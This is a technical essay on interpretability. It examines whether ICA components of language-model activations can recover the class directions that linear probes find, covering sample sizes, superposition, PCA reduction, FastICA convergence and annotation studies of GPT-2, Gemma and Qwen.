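If both scores tend to be higher in toxic texts, the class creates a positive covariance between them, and a negative covariance within the classes has to cancel it. Similarly, when a college admits applicants on the total of two test scores, admitted students with a high score on one test tend to have a lower score on the other, even if the scores are unrelated among applicants.

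In the example, the within-class correlation is only −0.07, but it applies to all 45 pairs of components. It reduces the within-class variance of the summed scores from 9.31 to 3.08, while the gap between the class means stays at 5.26. With a hundred components, the correlation is −0.007, too small to notice in any one pair, but it still raises the separation of the sum from 1.67 to 3. The best weights are the entries of $\delta$, so weighting each component by its class-mean gap gives the linear discriminant.

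A linear probe on all the components therefore does exactly as well as a probe on the whitened activations. In the early 2000s, some face-recognition studies found that ICA features beat PCA features, while others found a tie or the reverse. *Equivalence of some common linear feature extraction techniques for appearance-based object recognition* (Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen, 2006) traced much of the confusion to the classifiers. Many classifiers depend only on distances or angles between data points, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Since ICA is whitening followed by a rotation, such a classifier performs equally well on ICA components and whitened principal components.

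They tested this on a database of 40 people with ten photographs each, using a classifier that identifies the person in each photograph by finding the nearest known photograph. FastICA and whitened PCA performed equally with 5 to 200 components. Infomax gave somewhat different results because it doesn't force its components to be an exact rotation of the whitened data.

Logistic regression is also unaffected by rotation if it has no penalty or only a penalty on the overall length of the weight vector. With a penalty that favours having few nonzero weights, the result depends on the choice of axes.

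ICA and whitened PCA are no longer equivalent once only some of the components are kept. When Vicente and colleagues searched exhaustively for the best one, two or three of 5, 10 or 20 components, the two methods gave clearly different recognition rates, but neither was consistently better. They explain this with one set of points labelled in two ways. Under one labelling, an ICA direction separates the classes perfectly, and under the other, a principal component does better. Neither method uses the labels, so which one does better depends on how the classes happen to lie in the data.

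### What a component-by-component search misses

A component-wise search tests each component for a class difference and keeps those that pass a threshold. GPT-2 Small has up to 768 components per layer, so at the usual 5% level about 38 would pass by chance even if none differed between the classes. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which lowers the level to 0.0065% here. A component then passes only if its class-mean gap is at least about 4 standard errors ($z = 4$).

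With $n$ examples in each class, a component with separation $d$ has an expected $z$ of $d\sqrt{n/2}$. For balanced classes with $D = 3$ whose signal is shared by a hundred components, $d$ is 0.167. Setting the expected $z$ to 4 gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 4^2}{0.167^2} \approx 1{,}150.$$

So with 1,150 examples per class, or 2,300 in all, each of these hundred components has only a 50% chance of being detected. Detecting about ninety of them requires about 2,000 examples per class. If only ten components share the signal, 108 examples per class are enough for a 50% chance of detecting each one.

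Probing studies often use fewer examples. *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses 400, with 200 in each class. If a signal is spread evenly over a hundred components, each has a 1% chance of passing with that many examples, so the search would find about one of them on average.

That component's measured separation would also overstate its true separation. To pass, it needs an observed separation of at least 0.4, or an AUROC of about 0.61, while its true AUROC is 0.55. On new data its AUROC would fall back toward 0.55, and the result might seem not to have replicated. Loosening the threshold to $z = 2$ doesn't solve the problem, since only about 37 of the hundred would pass, along with about 30 of the 668 components unrelated to the class.

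The same 400 examples contain plenty of evidence that the classes differ. If there were no class difference, the sum of the 768 squared $z$-values would be about 768, with a standard deviation of 39. In this example the expected sum is about 280 higher, which is more than seven standard deviations.

This combined test works because it adds up a quantity that rotation doesn't change, which is also why it can't show whether ICA has concentrated the signal. All these figures rest on the assumptions that the average scores are roughly normal and that the ICA fit is fixed. With very heavy-tailed components and only 200 examples per class, it is safer to compare the results with those from randomly shuffled labels.

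### Labels made of several features

A composite label can also be a logical OR of features rather than a sum. Suppose a text is toxic if it has at least one of ten independent features, such as an insult or a threat, and each feature occurs in 6.7% of texts. Half of all texts are then toxic. Each feature occurs in 13% of the toxic texts and in none of the non-toxic ones, so a component that detects it perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.57 for toxicity.

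ICA should find these features easily, because each has an excess kurtosis of 10. Adding the ten scores separates the classes perfectly, but the sum has an excess kurtosis of only 1. Ranking the components by AUROC would make all ten look useless, even though none produces false positives. Checking how many of each component's highest-scoring texts are toxic would quickly reveal them.

Having a word for toxicity doesn't tell us whether a network represents it as one feature or a combination of several. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat "cat" and "car" as features but "cat plus car" as a mixture, though they admit they have no satisfactory definition of a feature. A probe trained on the label "cat or car" would still be very accurate, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that its label corresponds to a single feature.

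There is some direct evidence that networks build concepts from several parts. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups SAE features that activate together and treats each group as a concept, such as a country or a verb. The groups for China and "love" span nearly all of the model's layers, so they don't show how many directions a concept occupies within one layer, which is what matters for ICA. Liu and Han's "bank" example concerns single layers, and each meaning appeared as a mixture there too.

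Labels that describe a whole passage face a further difficulty, because components that need more context tend to have lower kurtosis. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs to respond by feeding the model longer and longer stretches, up to 11 tokens. In all three language models they studied, the rank correlation between context needed and kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50. One component in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after", needs only that token and has an excess kurtosis of 298. Another responds to a repeated section header, needs nearly eight tokens and has an excess kurtosis of 23.

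Labels such as toxicity and deception often depend on more than one word, so their features may be among those closer to Gaussian. Liu and Han present the relation only as a correlation, and even a value of 23 is far from Gaussian.

### When the class shifts several sources at once

In the examples so far, the sources were independent, but in a real network they may not be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem in its survey of interpretability methods. The class itself can create the dependence. If toxic texts have more profanity, anger and direct address than other texts, those three features are correlated over the whole dataset even if they are unrelated within each class.

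Suppose 100 signals have Laplace noise that is independent within each of two balanced classes, and each signal's mean is 0.3 standard deviations higher in one class than in the other. The full separation is $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$. After whitening, the class direction has an excess kurtosis of −0.96, while the 100 directions closest to the original signals each have an excess kurtosis of about 2.95.

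ICA has to choose 100 perpendicular directions. One classical criterion maximizes the sum of their squared kurtoses. The directions close to the signals score 868. Any set that reserves one direction for the class scores at most 857, because losing a heavy-tailed signal lowers the sum by more than the class direction raises it. ICA by this criterion therefore does not reserve a component for the class, and the directions close to the signals each have an AUROC of 0.55.

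The margin is narrow with Laplace noise and widens with heavier tails. With Gaussian noise, the class direction would score higher. The four GPT-2 Small components that Liu and Han use to illustrate their prompt tests have excess kurtoses between 23 and 298.

Measurements on word embeddings confirm that ICA components can still depend on each other. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, applied FastICA to 300-dimensional vectors from an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. For each pair of components, they averaged $s_i^2 s_j^2$, which gives 1 if the components are independent. Every pair was uncorrelated, as ICA requires, but the average was well above 1 for some pairs.

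The average was 1.93 for a food component ("dishes", "sauce") paired with a beer component, and 0.99 for the same food component paired with one for statesmen and astronomers. It was 2.32 for a genetics component paired with a chemistry component, and words such as "ribose" had extreme scores on both.

Oyama and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare the top words of 100 components with those of other components. In 69% of comparisons, it rated a component's most dependent partner closer in meaning than a randomly chosen, weakly dependent one. In 27%, it rated the random one closer. Linking the most dependent components put "license", "windows" and "cpu" in one group and "spacecraft", "aircraft" and "ship" in another. A label such as "computing" or "vehicles" would be split across the components of its group.

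A few words can dominate the measure because it multiplies squares. The value for "ribose" alone is 3,756. The study also covers only fixed word vectors, not the activations of a language model as it processes text.

### More features than dimensions

The worked case with 100 shifted signals has 101 independent causes (the 100 noise terms and the class) but only 100 dimensions. ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so at least one cause cannot have its own component.

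Elhage and colleagues proposed that neural networks routinely store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Because the features' directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature also looks like a slight activation of others. This interference is small if most features are inactive most of the time.

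Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trade-off as compression, in which features overlap more as more of them share the available dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

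The pentagon makes a hard case for ICA. No two of its five directions are at right angles, so ICA, which returns perpendicular directions on whitened data, can match at most one of them. Kurtosis doesn't even favour that one. If the five features are independent, with equal variance and excess kurtosis $k$, the score at angle $\varphi$ has excess kurtosis

$$\frac{k\,\sum_{j=0}^{4} \cos^4(\varphi - 72^\circ j)}{\left(\sum_{j=0}^{4} \cos^2(\varphi - 72^\circ j)\right)^2} = \frac{15/8}{(5/2)^2}\,k = 0.3\,k,$$

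which is the same at every angle. The sources can be as far from Gaussian as one likes, and a kurtosis search still has no reason to prefer any direction.

The total variance sets a more general limit. Suppose whitened activations in $d$ dimensions are a sum of $m$ independent features with variance one, and feature $j$ has the direction $a_j$. The overall covariance is the identity matrix, so the squared lengths $\|a_j\|^2$ add up to $d$ and average $d/m$. Feature $j$ can account for at most a fraction $\|a_j\|^2$ of any component's variance. With ten times as many features as dimensions, an average feature therefore accounts for at most 10% of any component's variance and contributes at most 1% of its own kurtosis to that component.

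The same limit applies to a linear probe. A balanced class that accounts for 10% of the variance along its best direction has a separation of 0.67 and, if the interference is roughly Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.68. An AUROC of 0.997 requires a share of nearly 80%. Superposition alone is therefore a poor explanation when a probe separates two balanced classes almost perfectly and no ICA component separates them nearly as well.

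Such a class may have an unusually clean direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) predicts this for features that are important or often active, while rare and unimportant ones share space. Alternatively, the probe may be adding up many features, as in the sum example. The estimate of 0.68 could also be too low for sparse features, since most are inactive on any given input, which makes the interference smaller than a Gaussian model predicts.

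Overcomplete ICA allows more components than dimensions. Wang and Seigal (2024) show in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the data determine the mixing matrix for almost all mixing matrices with up to $d(d-1)/2$ sources, provided at most one source is Gaussian. For 768 dimensions, that is 294,528 sources. The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) has a similar limit of $d(d+1)/2$.

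The data no longer determine the sources' values on each input, because a matrix with more columns than rows can't be inverted. A researcher would learn each feature's direction, but would need further assumptions, such as that few features are active at once, to estimate how active each feature is. The computation is also heavy, because Wang and Seigal's algorithm starts from all the fourth-order cumulants of the data. These extend excess kurtosis to groups of up to four coordinates, and in 768 dimensions there are 14.6 billion distinct ones to estimate.

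## What limited data, dimension reduction and failed convergence remove

ICA run on a million activations can miss a direction specific to one class, even if that direction is the most non-Gaussian in the whole distribution. The sample may be too small for FastICA to move away from its random starting point, or noise in the sample may look less Gaussian than the class does. A preprocessing step may have removed the direction, or the software may have rejected the layer because the algorithm did not converge.

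### How many activations FastICA needs

Ricci and colleagues studied data with a single non-Gaussian direction $v$, hidden in Gaussian noise:

$$x = S\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,\nu\, v + z\right)$$

Here $z$ is standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, $\nu$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, $\beta$ sets the strength of the signal and $S$ is the whitening matrix. This is the balanced two-class model in different notation, with $\nu$ as the class label and the class means $2\sqrt{\beta}$ within-class standard deviations apart. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives $D = 2$, an AUROC of 0.92 and an excess kurtosis of −0.5.

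With unlimited data, ICA would return $v$, since every other direction is Gaussian. The earlier figures for how much is lost without labels apply when the dimension is fixed and the search finds the best direction. Ricci and colleagues asked how the number of samples has to grow with the dimension $d$ when the search starts from a random vector.

| Method | Samples needed, constants omitted | At $d = 768$ |
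|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search with unlimited computation | $d$ | 768 |
| Best efficient algorithms | $d^2$ | 589,824 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, one sample per step | $d^3$ | 453 million |
| FastICA from a random start | $d^4$ | 348 billion |

"Efficient" means that the running time grows only as a power of $d$. The last column leaves out constants, so its figures are rough orders of magnitude, too imprecise for planning sample sizes. Liu and Han fitted GPT-2 Small with a million activations per layer, which is 1.7 times $d^2$. They mention that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE, but $d^4$ is at least 20 times larger than even that.

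Labels make the problem far easier. Measured in within-class standard deviations, the gap between two sample means differs from the true gap by an error of length about $2\sqrt{d/n}$. When the true gap is $D = 2$, about 768 labelled activations are enough to reduce the error to the length of the true gap.

A rough calculation with the kurtosis contrast shows where the fourth power comes from. A random unit vector in 768 dimensions has a dot product with $v$ of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Call this overlap $\alpha$, and let $\kappa$ be the excess kurtosis along $v$. Under the cubing rule, one FastICA step on unlimited data turns the vector into $\kappa\alpha^3 v$, which has length $|\kappa|/d^{3/2}$. On a sample of $n$ activations, each of the $d$ coordinates also picks up an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and together these errors have a length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal is longer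 than the error only if

$$\frac{|\kappa|}{d^{3/2}} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{d^4}{\kappa^2}.$$

Ignoring $\kappa$, the squared overlap is about $1/d$ at the start and $n/d^4$ after one step, so the step makes no progress with fewer than $d^3$ samples. Ricci and colleagues prove the same two thresholds for the standard contrasts, including log cosh. In their simulations with $d^2$ samples, the overlap stayed near $1/\sqrt{d}$ at every step. With $d^{3.2}$ samples FastICA recovered $v$ slowly and erratically, and with $d^4$ it recovered $v$ within a few steps.

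Besides speeding up convergence, the correction term in the FastICA update removes the contribution of the starting vector $w$. Without it, the kurtosis update on unlimited data would be $3w + \kappa\alpha^3 v$, which points almost exactly along $w$. Subtracting $3w$ leaves only the signal term, $\kappa\alpha^3 v$.

A full ICA fit has somewhat better odds than a single random start because it begins with 768 vectors, and the best of them has an overlap a little over three times the typical value. The required sample falls with the sixth power of the overlap, so this reduces it by a factor of roughly a thousand, but the fit still needs hundreds of millions of activations. Other algorithms need fewer. Ricci and colleagues reduce the requirement to about $d^2$ samples with gradient descent by averaging the objective over vectors far from the current one. This works only if the contrast suits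 the data, as kurtosis does but log cosh doesn't. A special initialisation scheme also gives FastICA a useful start from about $d^2$ samples, but researchers don't normally use it.

FastICA can need far fewer samples on real data than in this model. When Ricci and colleagues ran it on small patches of ImageNet photographs, it was stuck with $2d$ patches but made progress from the first step with $2d^2$. They ruled out skewness as the reason, because FastICA's even contrasts can't use it, and the algorithm found nothing on synthetic data with skewness but no excess kurtosis. Heavy tails alone didn't change the scaling either. Replacing $\nu$ with a Laplace variable made the results vary more between samples but still led to $d^4$.

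Their best explanation is that images are very non-Gaussian. The fourth moment of the scores along the filters that FastICA learned was more than twice its value along random directions, whereas the Laplace model gives a ratio of exactly two. The estimates converged slowly, so the exact ratio for images is uncertain. Images also contain many non-Gaussian directions, so a random start can lie near one of them. The test recorded only whether FastICA found any non-Gaussian direction, not whether it found a particular one.

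By the rough formula, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the excess kurtosis. One of Liu and Han's example components has an excess kurtosis of 23, while a balanced class with $D = 2$ has −0.5, so the class needs about 2,100 times as many activations. Better separation can't close this gap, because the excess kurtosis of a balanced class can't go below −2. A million activations may therefore be plenty for the heavy-tailed components of GPT-2 Small but far too few for a balanced class in the same layer.

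### Clusters and spikes that exist only in the sample

Besides missing the class direction, FastICA may return directions that look non-Gaussian only by chance. Grozavescu and Girolami show an extreme case of this for searches that minimise kurtosis, which would find balanced classes. If a dataset has an even number $n$ of points and at least $n - 1$ dimensions of pure Gaussian noise, some direction within the noise has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, although its true excess kurtosis is zero.

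Excess kurtosis equals −2 only when the scores take two values, $+c$ and $-c$, equally often. After centring, the scores of $n$ points along any direction must add up to zero. With $n - 1$ or more noise dimensions this is the only restriction, so for every list of $n$ numbers that adds up to zero, some direction produces scores proportional to it. One can therefore assign +1 to any half of the points and −1 to the other half, and solve linear equations for the direction. The true class direction will almost surely have some spread within each class, which keeps its sample kurtosis above −2, so the search will rank the noise direction above the true one.

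The same freedom lets a linear probe fit almost any labelling of a small training set. If someone fitted ICA at full dimension to the 400 training activations of a probe in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, more than $10^{118}$ ways of splitting them into two halves would all reach an excess kurtosis of −2. The true classes are one of those splits, and the objective doesn't favour it over the others.

Changing the contrast doesn't help when the dimension is this large relative to the sample. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies projections of independent Gaussian noise as the sample size $n$ and the dimension $d$ both grow. If $d/n$ grows without limit, some projection approximates any given distribution. If $d/n$ converges to a positive constant, only some non-Gaussian shapes are possible. All projections become Gaussian only if $d/n$ goes to zero.

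A million activations in 768 dimensions give a ratio below 0.001, which is close to the safe end, but a weak class signal can still disappear in what remains. Grozavescu and Girolami searched pure noise for the lowest sample kurtosis and found that, away from the floor of −2, it is about

$$-6.36\,\sqrt{m/n}$$

where $m$ is the number of noise dimensions. The table applies this to a layer of GPT-2 Small with one class direction and 767 noise dimensions. The last two columns describe the balanced class whose true kurtosis equals that of the best noise direction.

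| Activations | Lowest excess kurtosis in noise | $D$ of a class that matches it | AUROC of that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1.76 | 7.8 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | −0.56 | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.18 | 1.3 | 0.82 |
| 10,000,000 | −0.06 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

With 100,000 activations, a search for low kurtosis could select chance patterns over a class that a probe detects with an AUROC of 0.92. The table's values are extrapolations, since the measurements covered at most 252 noise dimensions and 25,600 points, and the formula is least reliable in the range of the first row. Real activations also aren't mostly Gaussian noise. The table is still useful as a warning about sample size. It is less strict than the $d^4$ result, because it covers only whether the class direction would have lower kurtosis than the chance patterns if the search reached it.

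A direction can also look heavy-tailed by chance. A whitened activation in 768 dimensions has a length of about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28. A direction that points at one activation gives it a score of about 28, while most others score between −2 and 2. That activation adds $768^2/n$ to the fourth moment, which is 59 in a sample of 10,000 and 0.6 in a sample of a million. Grozavescu and Girolami built such a direction in 256-dimensional data and measured a sample excess kurtosis of 88, where the true value was zero.

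Researchers who use ICA on brain recordings have long known about these artefacts. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warn that with too few samples or a lot of noise, ICA produces components that are flat except for one spike. When slow fluctuations dominate the signals, the false components are broad bumps, which are a worse problem. They demonstrate both problems on artificial signals and on magnetic brain recordings.

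Something like the bumps could plausibly appear in language-model activations. Liu and Han drew their million activations from the ten thousand documents in Pile-10k, an average of about a hundred per document. Tokens from one document share a topic and a style, and a component that responds throughout a single document would look heavy-tailed without representing anything general. For labels that describe whole passages, the effective sample size is probably closer to the number of documents than to the number of tokens.

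An algorithm may not find a misleading direction even when one exists. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) work out exactly which distributions a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can produce from pure Gaussian data when $n/d$ is fixed. They suggest that a projection whose distribution falls outside this set is evidence of real structure. That would be a more useful standard than non-Gaussianity, but the set is described by a stochastic control problem, and nobody has yet turned it into a routine test for ICA components.

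A natural response is to split the sample, search for a direction in one part and check the best one on the other. Grozavescu and Girolami tested this on two-class data in 16 dimensions, to which they added up to 240 coordinates of pure noise. The added noise doesn't change the accuracy of the best possible classifier. As they added coordinates, the direction found by the search became nearly perpendicular to the true one, and its kurtosis on fresh data stayed near zero, so the check correctly identified it as spurious.

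Validation couldn't supply the right direction, though. With 12,800 validation points, the true direction scored higher than the search's best candidate, but the search had never found the true direction. With only 800, noise in the validation data could make a spurious direction score higher than the true one. Doubling the data barely changed the direction that the unrestricted search found. Restricting the search to the four dimensions that contained the signal solved the problem, but nobody knows those dimensions in advance for a language model.

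### What PCA deletes before ICA begins

When the right dimensions are unknown, a common approach is to keep the principal components with the most variance and run ICA on those. Working in fewer dimensions reduces the sample sizes given above, since $d^4$ is about a million for $d = 32$. But this can discard a class direction, which may have very little variance.

Suppose activations have three independent kinds of noise, along directions A, B and C, and two balanced classes differ in their means as follows.

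| Direction | Within-class standard deviation | Gap between class means | Separation | AUROC | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 79.4% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 19.6% |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.998 | 1.0% |

The principal components lie almost exactly along A, B and C. Keeping two of them retains 99% of the variance but reduces the best attainable AUROC from 0.998 to 0.56. In the original units, the gap between the class means is as long along A as along C, so PCA keeps half of its squared length. The small within-class spread along C makes it a good direction for telling the classes apart, but also causes PCA to remove it.

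Without the reduction, whitening would have scaled C up to the same variance as A and B. With enough data, ICA would then have found C easily, because its excess kurtosis is −1.28 while A and B are close to Gaussian. After the reduction, neither a rotation nor a probe trained on the two remaining coordinates can recover C.

PCA works well when the class itself causes much of the variance. To measure how well, Grozavescu and Girolami multiplied the class signal by an adjustable gain and looked for the smallest gain at which each of two methods succeeded. One method estimated the signal's subspace by PCA, and the other searched for low kurtosis inside the true subspace, which they supplied. The variance contributed by the class grows with the square of the gain, while for weak signals its effect on kurtosis grows with the fourth power. Sampling errors in both shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so theory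 predicts that the smallest usable gain falls as $n^{-1/4}$ for PCA and only as $n^{-1/8}$ for kurtosis.

In 128 dimensions, increasing the sample from 4,096 to 262,144 points lowered the PCA threshold from 1.02 to 0.31 and the kurtosis threshold from 1.10 to 0.49. Across all settings, the ratio of the kurtosis threshold to the PCA threshold grew as $(n/d^2)^{0.156}$, reasonably close to the predicted exponent of 0.125. The prediction for the number of dimensions searched was less accurate. The kurtosis threshold rose with that number to the power 0.325 instead of 0.125, so going from 2 to 32 dimensions required a signal about 2.5 times as strong, compared with the predicted 1.4 times.

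With plenty of data, PCA can detect a weaker class than a kurtosis search can, even when that search starts in the right subspace. But this holds in a model where the class direction stands out by its variance. If some other direction varies more, PCA finds that one first. Grozavescu and Girolami saw the crossover between the methods move by a factor of about a hundred when they changed which direction varied most. In a language model, token position, formatting and word frequency may all cause more variance than toxicity.

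The same trade-off occurs in brain research. Artoni, Delorme and Makeig (2018) report in *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by principal component analysis* that reducing electrical brain recordings with PCA before running ICA lowered the quality of the ICA decomposition.

### When FastICA does not settle

FastICA can also fail to converge, which is easier to notice. Liu and Han use the name LIM for the change in a component's vector from one iteration to the next, and require it to fall below $10^{-4}$. If LIM is one minus the dot product of the two vectors, as in standard FastICA software, this means the vector has turned by less than one degree. The standard rule applies the threshold to the largest LIM in the layer, so a single oscillating component causes all 768 to be rejected.

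On GPT-2 Small with a million activations, only 2 of the 12 layers passed. Liu and Han raised this to 10 with two changes.

The first change is row normalisation, which divides each activation by its own length before centring and whitening. Without it, a handful of tokens with enormous activations can distort the whitening for all the others, because an activation 50 times the usual length counts 2,500 times as much in the covariance matrix. But if two classes differ only in the length of their activations, normalisation erases the difference. A probe trained on raw activations also isn't directly comparable with components fitted to normalised ones.

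Under the second change, Liu and Han accept a layer that fails the standard rule if the 95th percentile of LIM is below the threshold. This allows about 38 of 768 components to still be changing. They keep those components but mark them as unstable and avoid basing conclusions on them. The table gives the number of accepted layers for different sample sizes.

| Activations | Raw, standard rule | Normalised, standard rule | Raw, 95th-percentile fallback | Normalised, 95th-percentile fallback |
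|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

At a million activations, the two changes together also cut total iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. Normalisation accounts for most of the additional layers, although it added none at 100,000 activations.

In the top row, with normalisation, 9 layers passed the standard rule on just 1,000 activations, one more than on a million. With only 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, chance alone can produce almost perfect clusters and very sharp spikes, and FastICA can converge on these as readily as on real structure. Convergence means that the algorithm has found a stable point of its objective on that sample. A separate test is needed to tell whether another sample would give the same components.

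Failure to converge may also affect the components that matter here unevenly. The contrast is almost flat near a nearly Gaussian direction, so the sample does little to determine which of several neighbouring vectors FastICA stops at. A weakly separated balanced class has this kind of direction, and I expect it to be among the unstable 5% more often than a component for a single word.

 Liu and Han don't report what their unstable components respond to, so this remains a guess.

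For layers that fail both rules, Liu and Han halve the number of components and fit again, down to a minimum of 16. Standard FastICA software, whose interface theirs follows, reduces the number by keeping the principal components with the most variance. Each halving can therefore remove a class direction, as happened to C in the three-direction example. It is worth retraining the probe on the same reduced coordinates before concluding that ICA missed a class in such a layer. If the probe now fails too, the class was lost before ICA ran.

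## What experiments on trained networks show

Most of the obstacles described so far come from theory and synthetic data. Experiments on trained networks have measured three things: whether people can interpret a component, whether a few components together predict a class, and whether a search through the components finds the class direction. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A component that responds to the word "after" is easy to interpret but useless for detecting toxicity, and several components can predict toxicity together even when none of them is close to the direction a probe finds.

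### Two early comparisons

ICA first appeared in this research mostly as a baseline. Cunningham and colleagues included it in their 2023 work on SAEs for language models and scored each method's directions by how well a second language model could explain them. An earlier post from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, describes the procedure. The researchers ran Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 64-token fragments of web text and collected the fragments with the highest average score for each direction. They gave five of these to GPT-4, which wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the direction's score at every token of ten more fragments, five high-scoring and five random. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

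In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the SAE's features scored higher than every baseline, while ICA and PCA did no better than individual neurons, except for the first 30 or so principal components. The post shows the averages in charts. For scale, an SAE feature that GPT-4 explained as the dollar sign scored 0.38. Each method's average covered only 40 to 150 features. The later paper tested all six layers of the model, and SAEs outscored the baselines in all but the final layers.

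The SAE features had an obvious advantage in the threshold that sets their weak responses to zero, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because the features still beat the neurons after the researchers removed it. The arbitrary sign of an ICA component may matter more. If a component's heavy tail is negative, its highest-scoring fragments come from the uninformative side, and the post mentions no correction for this. The component for "after" that Liu and Han later found in GPT-2 Small scores about −22 on that word, so an explainer that saw only the highest scores would have missed it.

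Liu and Han instead criticise the software used for the 2023 baseline, the FastICA routine from the general-purpose Python library scikit-learn. They call it unoptimised and brittle on language-model activations, which is plausible because the unmodified procedure failed to converge on most layers of GPT-2 Small in their own tests. The amount of data can't account for much of the difference, since the 2023 baseline and each of their fits used about a million activations. They didn't repeat the automated explanation test with their improved components, so nobody knows how much of the 2023 deficit was due to the software.

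The other early comparison, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), looked for interpretable directions in an early layer, with 256 neurons, of a ResNet50 trained on small photographs. For each direction, it used a second network to measure how similar the five highest-scoring images looked to each other. On early layers, this kind of measure agreed with human choices moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.71.

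K-means, which groups the activations into clusters, produced the best directions, ahead of the SAEs, ICA, PCA and the other baselines. Its average index was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE, in arbitrary units where higher is better. As in the language-model test, the measure uses only the top of each direction's scores, so it could miss a component whose tail points the other way. Both comparisons are evidence about how easily a person or a model can name what a direction responds to, but neither tested whether ICA could find a labelled class.

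### What annotators found in 150 components

*ICA Lens* tested ICA on a larger scale, on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Liu and Han fitted ICA separately to the token embeddings and to the activations after each layer. They first compared the kurtosis of the ICA components, 32,768 random directions per layer, and the directions in public SAEs. The random directions were close to Gaussian. The SAE directions were clearly non-Gaussian, although SAE training doesn't reward this, and the ICA components were even less Gaussian.

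They then drew 50 components at random from each model, excluding any that had not converged. For each component, an annotator looked at the side with the strongest score, read the top examples, proposed a label and tested it on new sentences. The next table gives the annotators' confidence and the kind of pattern they saw. Seven of the eight unclear components have no pattern type.

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Unclear | Word, phrase or spelling | Sentence | Wider context or other |
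|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 29 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 98 | 20 | 25 |

Of the 150 components, 127 (85%) received a high-confidence label. Given the sample size, the true share among converged components could plausibly be between 78% and 90%.

A second expert then checked all 127 labels by writing pairs of similar sentences, one that should activate the component and one that shouldn't, and scored each label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none unsupported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8. For example, a component labelled "gaming language" had an activation of 21.5 on a sentence that began "Don't fight before dragon" and 0.2 on a similar sentence about dinner.

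The audit also narrowed many labels. For example, it changed "scientific research, citation" to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference list. That direction scored −16 on a formatted reference to a well-known paper but only 0.1 on an ordinary sentence about the same paper. The original label could easily have misled someone searching for a direction that represents science.

In the audits, the second expert could see the first label, so the check wasn't blind. Liu and Han also didn't put PCA components, SAE features or random directions through the same procedure, so the 85% doesn't show that ICA does better than these alternatives.

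Most of the labelled components need very little text to respond. Liu and Han tested them on longer and longer stretches of text, and counted a component as responding once it was back among the 15 largest scores with its original sign. Half of the high-confidence components in Gemma needed an average of 1.3 tokens or fewer, and the same was true in Qwen. The negative correlation between kurtosis and required context, reported earlier, may explain why ICA returns so many components that are easy to label. The most non-Gaussian ones tend to respond to a single word or a fixed phrase, which is obvious from their top examples.

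None of the 150 labels is toxicity, deception or anything equally abstract. The closest is perhaps "accusation of bad behavior" in Gemma. ICA may still find such concepts, since a random sample of 150 can easily miss a component that exists. But the labels show that a high proportion of components can be interpretable even when few or none match the classes that people usually probe for.

In the full list of audited components, all 127 high-confidence components have an excess kurtosis of at least 1.2, and half of the GPT-2 Small sample has a value of 24 or more. Chance spikes in a sample of a million add only about 0.6. Only one of the 150 components, from layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, has the negative excess kurtosis that a balanced class would produce. Under the two-Gaussian model, its value of −1.1 would fit two balanced groups 3.4 standard deviations apart. The annotators couldn't work out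 what this component represents.

One component is too little evidence for a conclusion, and a flat distribution would also have negative kurtosis. But annotating components from extreme examples works much better for heavy-tailed components than for two-humped ones, in which thousands of activations sit near the top of each hump and none stands out. The lack of negative kurtosis may also be partly due to the data, because Liu and Han fitted ICA to general text, in which classes such as toxicity are presumably rare.

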